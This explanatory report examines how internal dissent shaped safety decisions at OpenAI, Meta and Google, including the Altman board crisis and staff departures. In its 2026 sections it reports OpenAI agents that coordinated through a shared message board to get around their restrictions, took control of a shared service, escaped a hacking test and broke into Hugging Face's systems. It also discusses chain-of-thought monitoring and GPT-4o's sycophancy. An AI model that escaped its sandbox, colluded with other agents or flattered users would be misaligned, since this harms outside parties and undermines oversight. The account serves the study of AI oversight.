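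By then some investors were asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The company faced at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that these were among its biggest risks. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children. It mentions, too, the worldwide condemnation of xAI after people used its Grok chatbot to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. OpenAI was also cutting side projects, and announced the end of its video app Sora the same week.

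The staff and advisers therefore can't take all the credit. By January they had made most of their arguments, but OpenAI was still going ahead. Their objections and the technical trouble probably helped by delaying the launch until the investors and lawsuits made it seem not worth the risk.

Nobody can measure the harm an unlaunched product would have caused, so later events can't fully show who was right. The warning about minors looks sound. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that the protections OpenAI had promised in its ChatGPT for Teens weren't working properly, though that is a different product (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The warning about dependence is plausible but untested, and adults who wanted the feature have gone without it. The feature still had no launch date in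 September 2026 (Crítica, 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*).

### Meta's AI companions

In early 2024, Meta released companion chatbots, some of which could have romantic and sexual conversations with users. The public knows about the internal argument over them mainly because New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children and obtained employees' emails and messages. The state's attorney general quoted them in a court filing in January 2026.

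Senior staff at Meta objected to letting adults create romantic AI companions under 18. Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that it was not "advisable or defensible" to market such a product. Antigone Davis, global head of safety, wanted to block adults from creating these companions because "it sexualizes minors", as quoted by The Western Journal, a conservative American news site. Other staff worried about what the chatbots might say to real children. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the leaders of the AI group had refused and called it Mark Zuckerberg's decision.

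Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* reports that New Mexico alleges Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The evidence about Zuckerberg himself comes from other people's descriptions of his views. The filing cites no messages that he wrote, according to a Reuters report carried by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH. By those descriptions, he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors, but he wanted to present the product in terms of choice and "non-censorship", according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". The state's lawyers did choose documents that helped their case, but Sinha and Davis's objections are in writing, and Meta released the companions anyway.

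In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. In January 2026, about two years after Sinha's warning and days before the filing became public, Meta cut off teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version.

Documents shown at the trial in New Mexico included test results that the objectors don't seem to have had in 2024. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that in Meta's own tests, its chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time. Testers usually choose prompts that are likely to make a model fail, so this figure doesn't mean that 70% of children's conversations went wrong. It does suggest that the safety staff had good reason to doubt the chatbots'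 safeguards.

In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Instagram and Facebook were and exposing young users to harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Newsday's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that in August a court ordered the company to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. Both sums concern Meta's platforms as a whole, so they are weaker evidence about the companions than their size might suggest. Meta's withdrawal of the companions from teenagers is better evidence that the objectors were right, although a company about to face a jury might withdraw a product it still considers safe.

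### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. News of the contract came out in March 2018. Thousands of employees then signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). (Fortune (2018) put the number of resignations in the dozens.)

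The Google employees who opposed Maven had a moral objection that no test of the software could have answered. Many of them wouldn't have wanted Google to help target drone strikes even if the software never misidentified anyone. They had influence because there were many of them and they would have been hard to replace. The resignations ("exit" in Hirschman's terms) also made the petition ("voice") harder to ignore.

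On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract and said the backlash had been bad for Google. The concession was fairly small, since Google continued the work until the contract ended in March 2019 and didn't promise to refuse other military AI contracts, as The Intercept (2018) reported. But a week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published principles that committed Google not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

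The pledge lasted less than seven years. On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles with vaguer language that could allow both uses, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, an American privacy organisation. In 2026 Google agreed to supply its Gemini models to the Pentagon for "any lawful purpose". Employees protested again but seemed to have much less leverage this time, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news project. One critic complained that Google couldn't veto how the Pentagon used the models and had promised to change the models' safety filters on request, according to Fortune (2026).

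Google's managers wrote the pledge and could remove it without asking anyone, because the employees had won a change of policy but no committee seat, contract or other way to enforce it. The employees had also lost bargaining power. OpenAI and xAI had made similar agreements with the Pentagon before Google did, so a researcher who resigned in protest might well end up working for another military supplier. The engineers on Maven knew they were working on drone footage, but a general-purpose model such as Gemini has so many uses that its developers may not know which are military.

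Whether the protesters succeeded depends on what they wanted. They kept Google out of Maven and probably out of some other military work for several years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Later events can't show who was right about the ethics, and someone who thinks democracies need the best military AI would consider Google's absence a loss.

### Why some objections worked

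| Dispute | Basis of the objection | Outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' impressions, against favourable user data | Users' complaints, after release | Released, then withdrawn within a week |
| Erotic chat in ChatGPT | Advisers' expertise and measured errors in age checks | Investors and lawsuits, before release | Shelved |
| Meta's companions | Safety staff's judgement, with test results later | Press reports and a state lawsuit, after release | Released, then closed to teenagers about two years later |
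| Project Maven | Moral objection by thousands of staff | Publicity, during the contract | Contract not renewed, but weapons pledge dropped in 2025 |

Hard data seems to help objectors, but it isn't essential. Executives can check an error rate of 12% but not a feeling that a model is off, and OpenAI's managers preferred the evidence they could measure. The Maven protesters had no data and still won. Data may matter most to small groups, such as a team of testers, because a few people can't threaten to disrupt the company.

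Timing mattered in each case. The GPT-4o testers raised their doubts at the last stage before launch, after engineers had done the work and the user data had come in. Repeated delays to erotic chat gave its opponents months to find allies. Google's executives could give in by letting the Maven contract run out instead of breaking it. A lab could create such an opportunity on purpose by making risky products expire unless somebody renews them.

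None of the objectors seems to have had a powerful sponsor at the start. At Meta, the heads of safety and child safety both objected, but their positions gave them no authority over the product. Altman had personally announced erotic chat, so anyone who wanted to stop it had to change the chief executive's mind. Investors may have eventually acted as sponsors, since Altman needed their money and they asked the same question as his staff, though for a different reason.

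Outside pressure is the explanation that best fits all four cases. It came before release for erotic chat but after release for GPT-4o and Meta's companions, which largely explains why, of these three, only erotic chat never reached users. But investors, users and courts respond mainly to harm they can see or that might cost them money. They would be much less useful against a rare but catastrophic risk, which may give no visible sign until it is too late to withdraw the product.

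Four cases are too few to prove any of this. Suppose we count erotic chat and Maven as successes and the other two as failures, then look for a feature that only the successes share. A feature that occurred in two of the four cases by chance would match the successes one time in six. If we checked four unrelated features of this kind, we would have about a 52% chance of finding at least one match.

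Selection bias also makes outside pressure look more important than it is, because reporters and courts usually uncover arguments that people outside the company already care about. The Replika dispute may be a success that drew little attention at the time. Krueger and her colleagues argued through memos and Slack messages, OpenAI stopped supplying the app, and most people heard about the dispute only five years later, when reporters were investigating something else.

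## What happened when OpenAI's factions fought for control?

The dispute over Replika concerned one customer. A much larger argument, over who should run OpenAI, left the fullest public record of factions inside an AI lab. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that Sam Altman had referred to the company's competing groups as "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff. Roughly, some people wanted to explore what the technology could do, some worried about its dangers, and some wanted to build products. In the five years after that email, several of the most worried left to found a competitor, and others backed a failed attempt to remove Altman. By August 2024, about half of the staff working on long-term safety had left.

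### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Both criticised OpenAI and Altman afterwards, according to Fortune (2025). In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

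The split was also about jobs. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have co-founder Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever discussed this under oath in October 2025, as part of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he faults Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair, but he admitted that he didn't know them precisely, and his own authority had been at stake.

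The sides kept changing. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, according to the *OpenAI email archives*, which came out through the litigation. Brockman later became one of Altman's closest allies, while Sutskever, who had opposed Amodei, became the main witness against Altman. The people who tried to remove Altman in 2023 were a temporary alliance, unlike the group that founded Anthropic.

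### What the directors knew

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Three directors left during 2023, and the others couldn't agree on replacements, much like directors in the deadlock models. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

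The independent directors had their own reasons to worry. Toner testified at the trial that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). According to the reporter Keach Hagey, whose account is summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three features of GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. McCauley told the court that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and that senior leaders had brought them complaints (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

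At the independent directors' request, Sutskever put together a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He thought the board should fire Altman. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

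The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. One complaint was that Altman had misled Murati about whether the new GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the safety board. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the board had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He hadn't spoken to the company lawyer whose opinion was in dispute. The memo suggested people the directors might interview, but he couldn't recall any discussion of interviewing them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he hadn't learned any facts that changed his view.

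Altman said at the trial in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board," California Insider reported. The jury didn't decide whether that was true, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

The directors therefore had a good deal of evidence about Altman's honesty and very little that any particular model was dangerous. His honesty still mattered for safety, because a board can't oversee a release if it doesn't believe the chief executive it depends on for test results. But a gradual loss of trust is harder to explain to several hundred employees than a failed test.

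### Why staff heard almost nothing

Around noon on Friday, November 17, 2023, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, expecting to meet Sutskever alone. The three independent directors were also on the call, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. They dismissed him and said publicly, without giving examples, that he had not been consistently candid.

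The plan to remove Altman was secret from the beginning. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". The directors had made Murati interim chief executive, and after the dismissal, according to Hagey, they felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence came from her. They expected her to calm the staff, but she soon joined the executives pressing for Altman's return.

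The board said little, so staff heard other people's accounts. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told them that the decision had nothing to do with safety or wrongdoing and was a "breakdown in communication", according to a memo that The Washington Post obtained. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Sutskever hadn't expected staff to feel strongly either way.

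The directors probably lost support over two other decisions. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, defeating its mission, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. A non-profit can coherently hold that view, but stating it was a poor way to win over people whose jobs were at risk. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, but testified that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

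### How employees and investors reversed the decision

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it could hire the staff. On Monday, November 20, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. OpenAI employees published a letter demanding that the board resign and stating that Microsoft had jobs for all of them. By that afternoon, 90% of employees had signed it, according to Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal had put that deal in doubt.

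Sutskever signed too, around the time he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. His signature shows why the 90% is a poor measure of trust in Altman. Some people may have signed to save the company or their savings, or because almost everyone around them already had. The directors had also failed to win over even Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever and was responsible for the company's long-term safety research. Leike publicly called for the board to resign.

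By late Tuesday the two sides had a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his seat, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, but Altman regained his seat in March 2024. By then the law firm WilmerHale had investigated his removal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the old directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him.

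### The promised computing power

The safety staff who remained still depended on the leadership for resources. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and had promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Leaders repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips, which held up its more ambitious research.

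One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, it could have kept its promise by giving the team 5% of the July 2023 amount each year, a share that would have fallen from 5% of the company's total in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. A promise of a certain number of chips each quarter would have been much easier to enforce.

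Five sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. According to Kahn's sources, Murati helped decide on the refusals, although she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, so the conflict wasn't simply between him and the safety staff.

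### Two dismissals and a week of tests

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Sutskever, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. He later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had told him that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent the board criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. The public evidence doesn't settle why he was dismissed, but colleagues could see that OpenAI had fired an ally of Sutskever five months after Sutskever lost his board seat.

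The next month OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the first big test of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and staff then completed the tests for catastrophic risks in a single week to meet the May launch date. Some of them complained, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, and one person said, "We basically failed at the process."

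A member of the preparedness team gave the newspaper a more favourable account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities. In April it had agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version it had already tested. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* says that more than 100 outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June.

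The fallback version was a sensible precaution, because OpenAI could have released it instead if the test results were bad. But it also protected the launch date, and a team that needed another week to understand an ambiguous result would still have had to ask for a delay. The Safety Advisory Group also had less time than usual, and the preparedness team had to warn it in advance. Most staff expected the model to pass, and there is no public evidence that the short tests missed a catastrophic danger. OpenAI's decision may well have been right, but anyone with doubts had very little time to show that it was wrong.

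### Half the safety staff leave

OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation the day after the GPT-4o launch. Leike resigned later that week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, into other research groups. Former employees were slow to add details, partly because under OpenAI's exit agreements they could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

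In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By his estimate, about 14 had left. If 15% of such a group normally left each year, about three would have left in eight months. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and had been gone for four months, so his count is rough. It also excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products. But Goldman names ten people who had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

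Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" crucial.

OpenAI continued to lose safety staff. Rosie Campbell, who worked on its AGI Readiness team, testified that the company told her in late 2024 it would dissolve the team. She could have looked for another job at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the same work, so she left. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced.

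### Why the safety side lost

The directors' mistakes explain much of what happened in November 2023. They had the legal power and the votes to dismiss Altman, but they lost within five days. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors hadn't checked the memo's claims with the people it named, secured Murati's lasting support or prepared an explanation for staff. Sutskever has a financial reason to be kind to OpenAI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion. But his admissions mostly concern his own errors, which makes them easier to believe.

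A better campaign might still have failed. If the directors had investigated more slowly, Altman might have found out and looked for allies or pushed to fill the empty board seats. Although the directors had the power to fire him, they couldn't stop employees from following him to Microsoft. About 30 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, or 4%, worked on long-term safety, too few to keep the company running even if all of them had backed the board.

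The fight over computing power is better evidence that people who control money and jobs usually win. The Superalignment team wasn't trying to remove anyone, and a public promise supported its request for chips, but the leadership still refused. If the source who said the shortage began early is right, the team was already losing this argument before the board made its mistakes.

A safety camp need not always lose. Employees decided the outcome in November 2023 as much as investors did, because Microsoft's offer to hire them was valuable only if they accepted it. Thousands of Google employees had earlier used the same power against their executives over Project Maven. OpenAI's directors might have won with a few hundred engineers on their side, but they had withheld the evidence from them.

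A more favourable view is that OpenAI could function again once the fight was over. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in June 2024 that most employees seemed content and that many people still wanted to work there. The old board couldn't agree on new members, and few companies can operate for long when the directors and the chief executive don't trust each other, so someone had to leave.

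But this argument is about whether OpenAI could make decisions, and it gives little evidence about whether those decisions were good. Altman's return ended the conflict on the board, but the dispute over safety continued lower down, among people with less power to win it. His return didn't permanently end conflict among the executives either, since Murati and Bob McGrew, the research executive who had relayed the refusals of computing power, both left in September 2024. By then OpenAI had also lost many of the people most likely to ask for a second week of tests.

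### Did founding Anthropic reduce the risk?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI instead of continuing to push for change from inside, and in doing so created a competitor. The rivalry affected OpenAI's decisions within two years. Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic did have one, and later said it had held it back that year to avoid speeding up the race. Holding it back didn't prevent the race, which Anthropic may have helped start by existing as a competitor.

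Anthropic gave safety researchers somewhere to continue their work, and Leike and Schulman both moved there in 2024. Anthropic also published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have been planning a similar document anyway, but Anthropic's policy made it harder for OpenAI to go without one.

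Anthropic has reduced the overall risk only if it lowered the risk from other labs by more than it added. Suppose the other labs together would have had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic adds an independent 2% chance of its own. The total stays at 10% only if Anthropic's example and research reduce the others' risk to about 8.2%, a cut of nearly a fifth. If competition also makes the others hurry, the cut has to be larger. These numbers are invented, but they show that the safest lab can still raise the overall risk.

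The answer also depends on what the founders could have achieved by staying. If the directors lost mainly through their own mistakes, the founders might have done better, since they were senior researchers who understood the company, and their departure left OpenAI without critics it needed in 2023. If they would have lost anyway because the leadership controlled the money and computing power, as Leike's team did, their departure mattered much less to OpenAI. There is clearer evidence up to 2024 that the split sped up the race than that it made any other lab safer, so the split probably raised the risk in those years.

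## Did internal disagreement help or hurt OpenAI's safety decisions in 2026?

It is hard to find a safety decision that OpenAI got right or wrong in 2026 because an internal objection succeeded or failed. Its worst failure of the year followed warnings that didn't reach the people who needed them. It paused training twice in response to incidents and under existing rules, although some of the most worried staff had helped to build its safety procedures. The clearest harm from conflict came in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who say their colleagues are now afraid to speak.

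### The warnings before the break-in

When OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI staff had been seeing signs of trouble for more than six weeks. The signs came from tests and training runs in which agents were mostly supposed to work alone and offline, but some had been leaving notes for each other in a shared internal service, which OpenAI calls a message board, and some had reached the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day in August.

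| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service | They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7 |
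| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | They began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, within a week of the restart. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Their staff fixed the security holes they had found, but the leaders missed the larger problem, that agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that the May team had seen this a month before the June alarm. The responders on June 27 had also seen the message board, eight days before the July incident, so the information failed to reach the right people twice.

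Letting the test continue on June 27 may have looked reasonable, because an alarm about hacking is easy to explain away during a hacking test. Suppose agents are really getting out in only one of every 50 such cases. The responders might also have known about the forbidden internet access in May. If a finding like that is ten times as likely when agents are getting out as when they aren't, the chance rises from 2% to about 17%, which seems high enough to justify stopping the test for a day.

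### Overruled, or never told?

In its account of May, June and early July, OpenAI doesn't mention anyone who argued for stopping the tests and lost. If that account is complete, the failure resembles a hidden profile, with the evidence scattered among people who never pooled it. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the May team told anyone what it had seen, or how they responded. If the team asked for tighter controls and a manager refused, that would be overruled dissent, and OpenAI could still have published the same description of May.

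The outside investigation doesn't settle whether internal disagreement helped or hurt. Two METR staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI, but their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers only June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the May warning. They also studied what the agents did rather than how the staff responded. OpenAI is still reviewing its handling of the early signs. It wrote in its summary that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have".

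An earlier decision about which work to monitor may have mattered more than any of these. OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) to monitor many training runs and most of its employees' coding agents, but it didn't run this software on the hacking tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The public record doesn't show whether anyone argued for monitoring these tests.

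Encouraging dissent wouldn't have been enough on June 27, because the responders could have argued at length without learning what the May team knew. OpenAI's remedy fits the problem fairly well. It has promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Somebody who had to approve the July 7 restart might have asked what else the agents had been doing.

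### The safety teams get a new boss

On July 10, Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader. The merger came too late to explain the missed warnings of May and June, and it wasn't a response to the break-in, which began on July 11.

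Mark Chen, the chief research officer and Glaese's boss, told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This is a good argument because the GPT-4o testers raised their doubts only just before launch.

The new structure makes safety researchers less independent. A safety researcher who wants to delay a model now has to persuade Glaese, who is also responsible for research and whose own boss runs it. She may well be fair, but she can settle a dispute before the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive hears about it. OpenAI has moved away from the arrangement that seemed to work best in banks, where risk officers reported directly to the board.

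Chen's memo to staff is also some of the best evidence of pressure to release quickly. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a post on the blog aidatumpoint, quotes him as writing that demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and had greatly shortened its release cycles. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

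### What happened to the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told The Next Web that leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. Both accounts have senior staff looking after separate risks, and they differ mainly on whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

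The Next Web argued that no single team now has a complete view of safety. It also argued the opposite case, that people can file warnings with a central team and nobody acts on them, while specialists working beside the engineers notice problems sooner. The Hugging Face warnings partly support both views. People close to the models noticed the trouble, but nobody put their observations together. The Preparedness team still existed in May and June, so having a central team clearly wasn't enough by itself.

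Turnover probably made things worse, because staff who want to pass on a warning need to know whose job it is to hear it, and by mid-August many of those jobs had changed hands. Besides Heidecke, OpenAI lost its head of ethics, its chief futurist and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios doesn't report that any of them left over a safety decision, and one of its sources described the wider executive departures as a long-overdue clearing out of poor performers.

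### A protest that the bosses signed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow that process.

The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after OpenAI dismissed them. Only about 30 people at the company worked on long-term safety in early 2024, so worry about the pace of development had probably spread well beyond the safety teams.

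The signatures are weak evidence of dissent, though. Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the same statement as Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest. It calls for government action and contains no request to OpenAI, so an employee could sign it and still want to release the next model on schedule. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that going slower would help but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

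It may still have had some influence. The three researchers credit Wang with coining the term "pacing", and within weeks OpenAI used the word in the title of its August announcement about tighter controls. Adopting a word doesn't commit a company to anything, but once the chief research officer has publicly agreed that development may need to slow down, an engineer can say so in a meeting without seeming disloyal.

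### Why OpenAI paused twice

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment work during the pause. Eight days later, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI gave two reasons for tightening its controls: the Hugging Face incident and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. The second followed from its own rules, which require safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. Because the rule was already in place, nobody would have had to win an argument about whether such a model needed extra protection. Safety staff may still have pressed for the pause, but The Next Web noted that as of mid-August OpenAI hadn't said who made the decision.

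People still have to decide when a rule applies. In February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, and safety experts said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said it hadn't shown that ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes this dispute and says the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly worked independently for days. The Hugging Face break-in is the most obvious explanation for why OpenAI read its rules narrowly in February but cautiously in August.

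In the second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On June 27, staff had let a test run even though they knew that agents were using an improvised message board. In September, a question that one agent sent to an outside chatbot led to an 11-day halt. OpenAI had clearly become more cautious, but a very public break-in had happened in between, so internal disagreement may not have been the cause. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the company needed all 11 days.

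OpenAI may have made a larger sacrifice in the same month. Smith (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, on the conservative site RedState, that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

Worried staff may have influenced OpenAI more through their ordinary work than by objecting. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy. Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI made safety cases part of its procedures in November, after dismissing her.

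### The case against three researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, the day the second pause ended, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

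A week later, the three published their letter to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its Mission Advisory Council and the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI responded the next day that the three had "violated clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI hasn't published specific charges. The researchers say they heard the accusations below from the company or as rumours, and their replies come from their letter and their posts on X.

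| Person accused | Accusation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | None stated in the letter, which defends his contacts with other organisations | He kept his managers informed, believed senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
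| All three (rumour) | They leaked details of Astra's design to The Information | They didn't, and the article damaged their own work |
| All three (rumour) | They were involved in sharing a board-level memo | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption |

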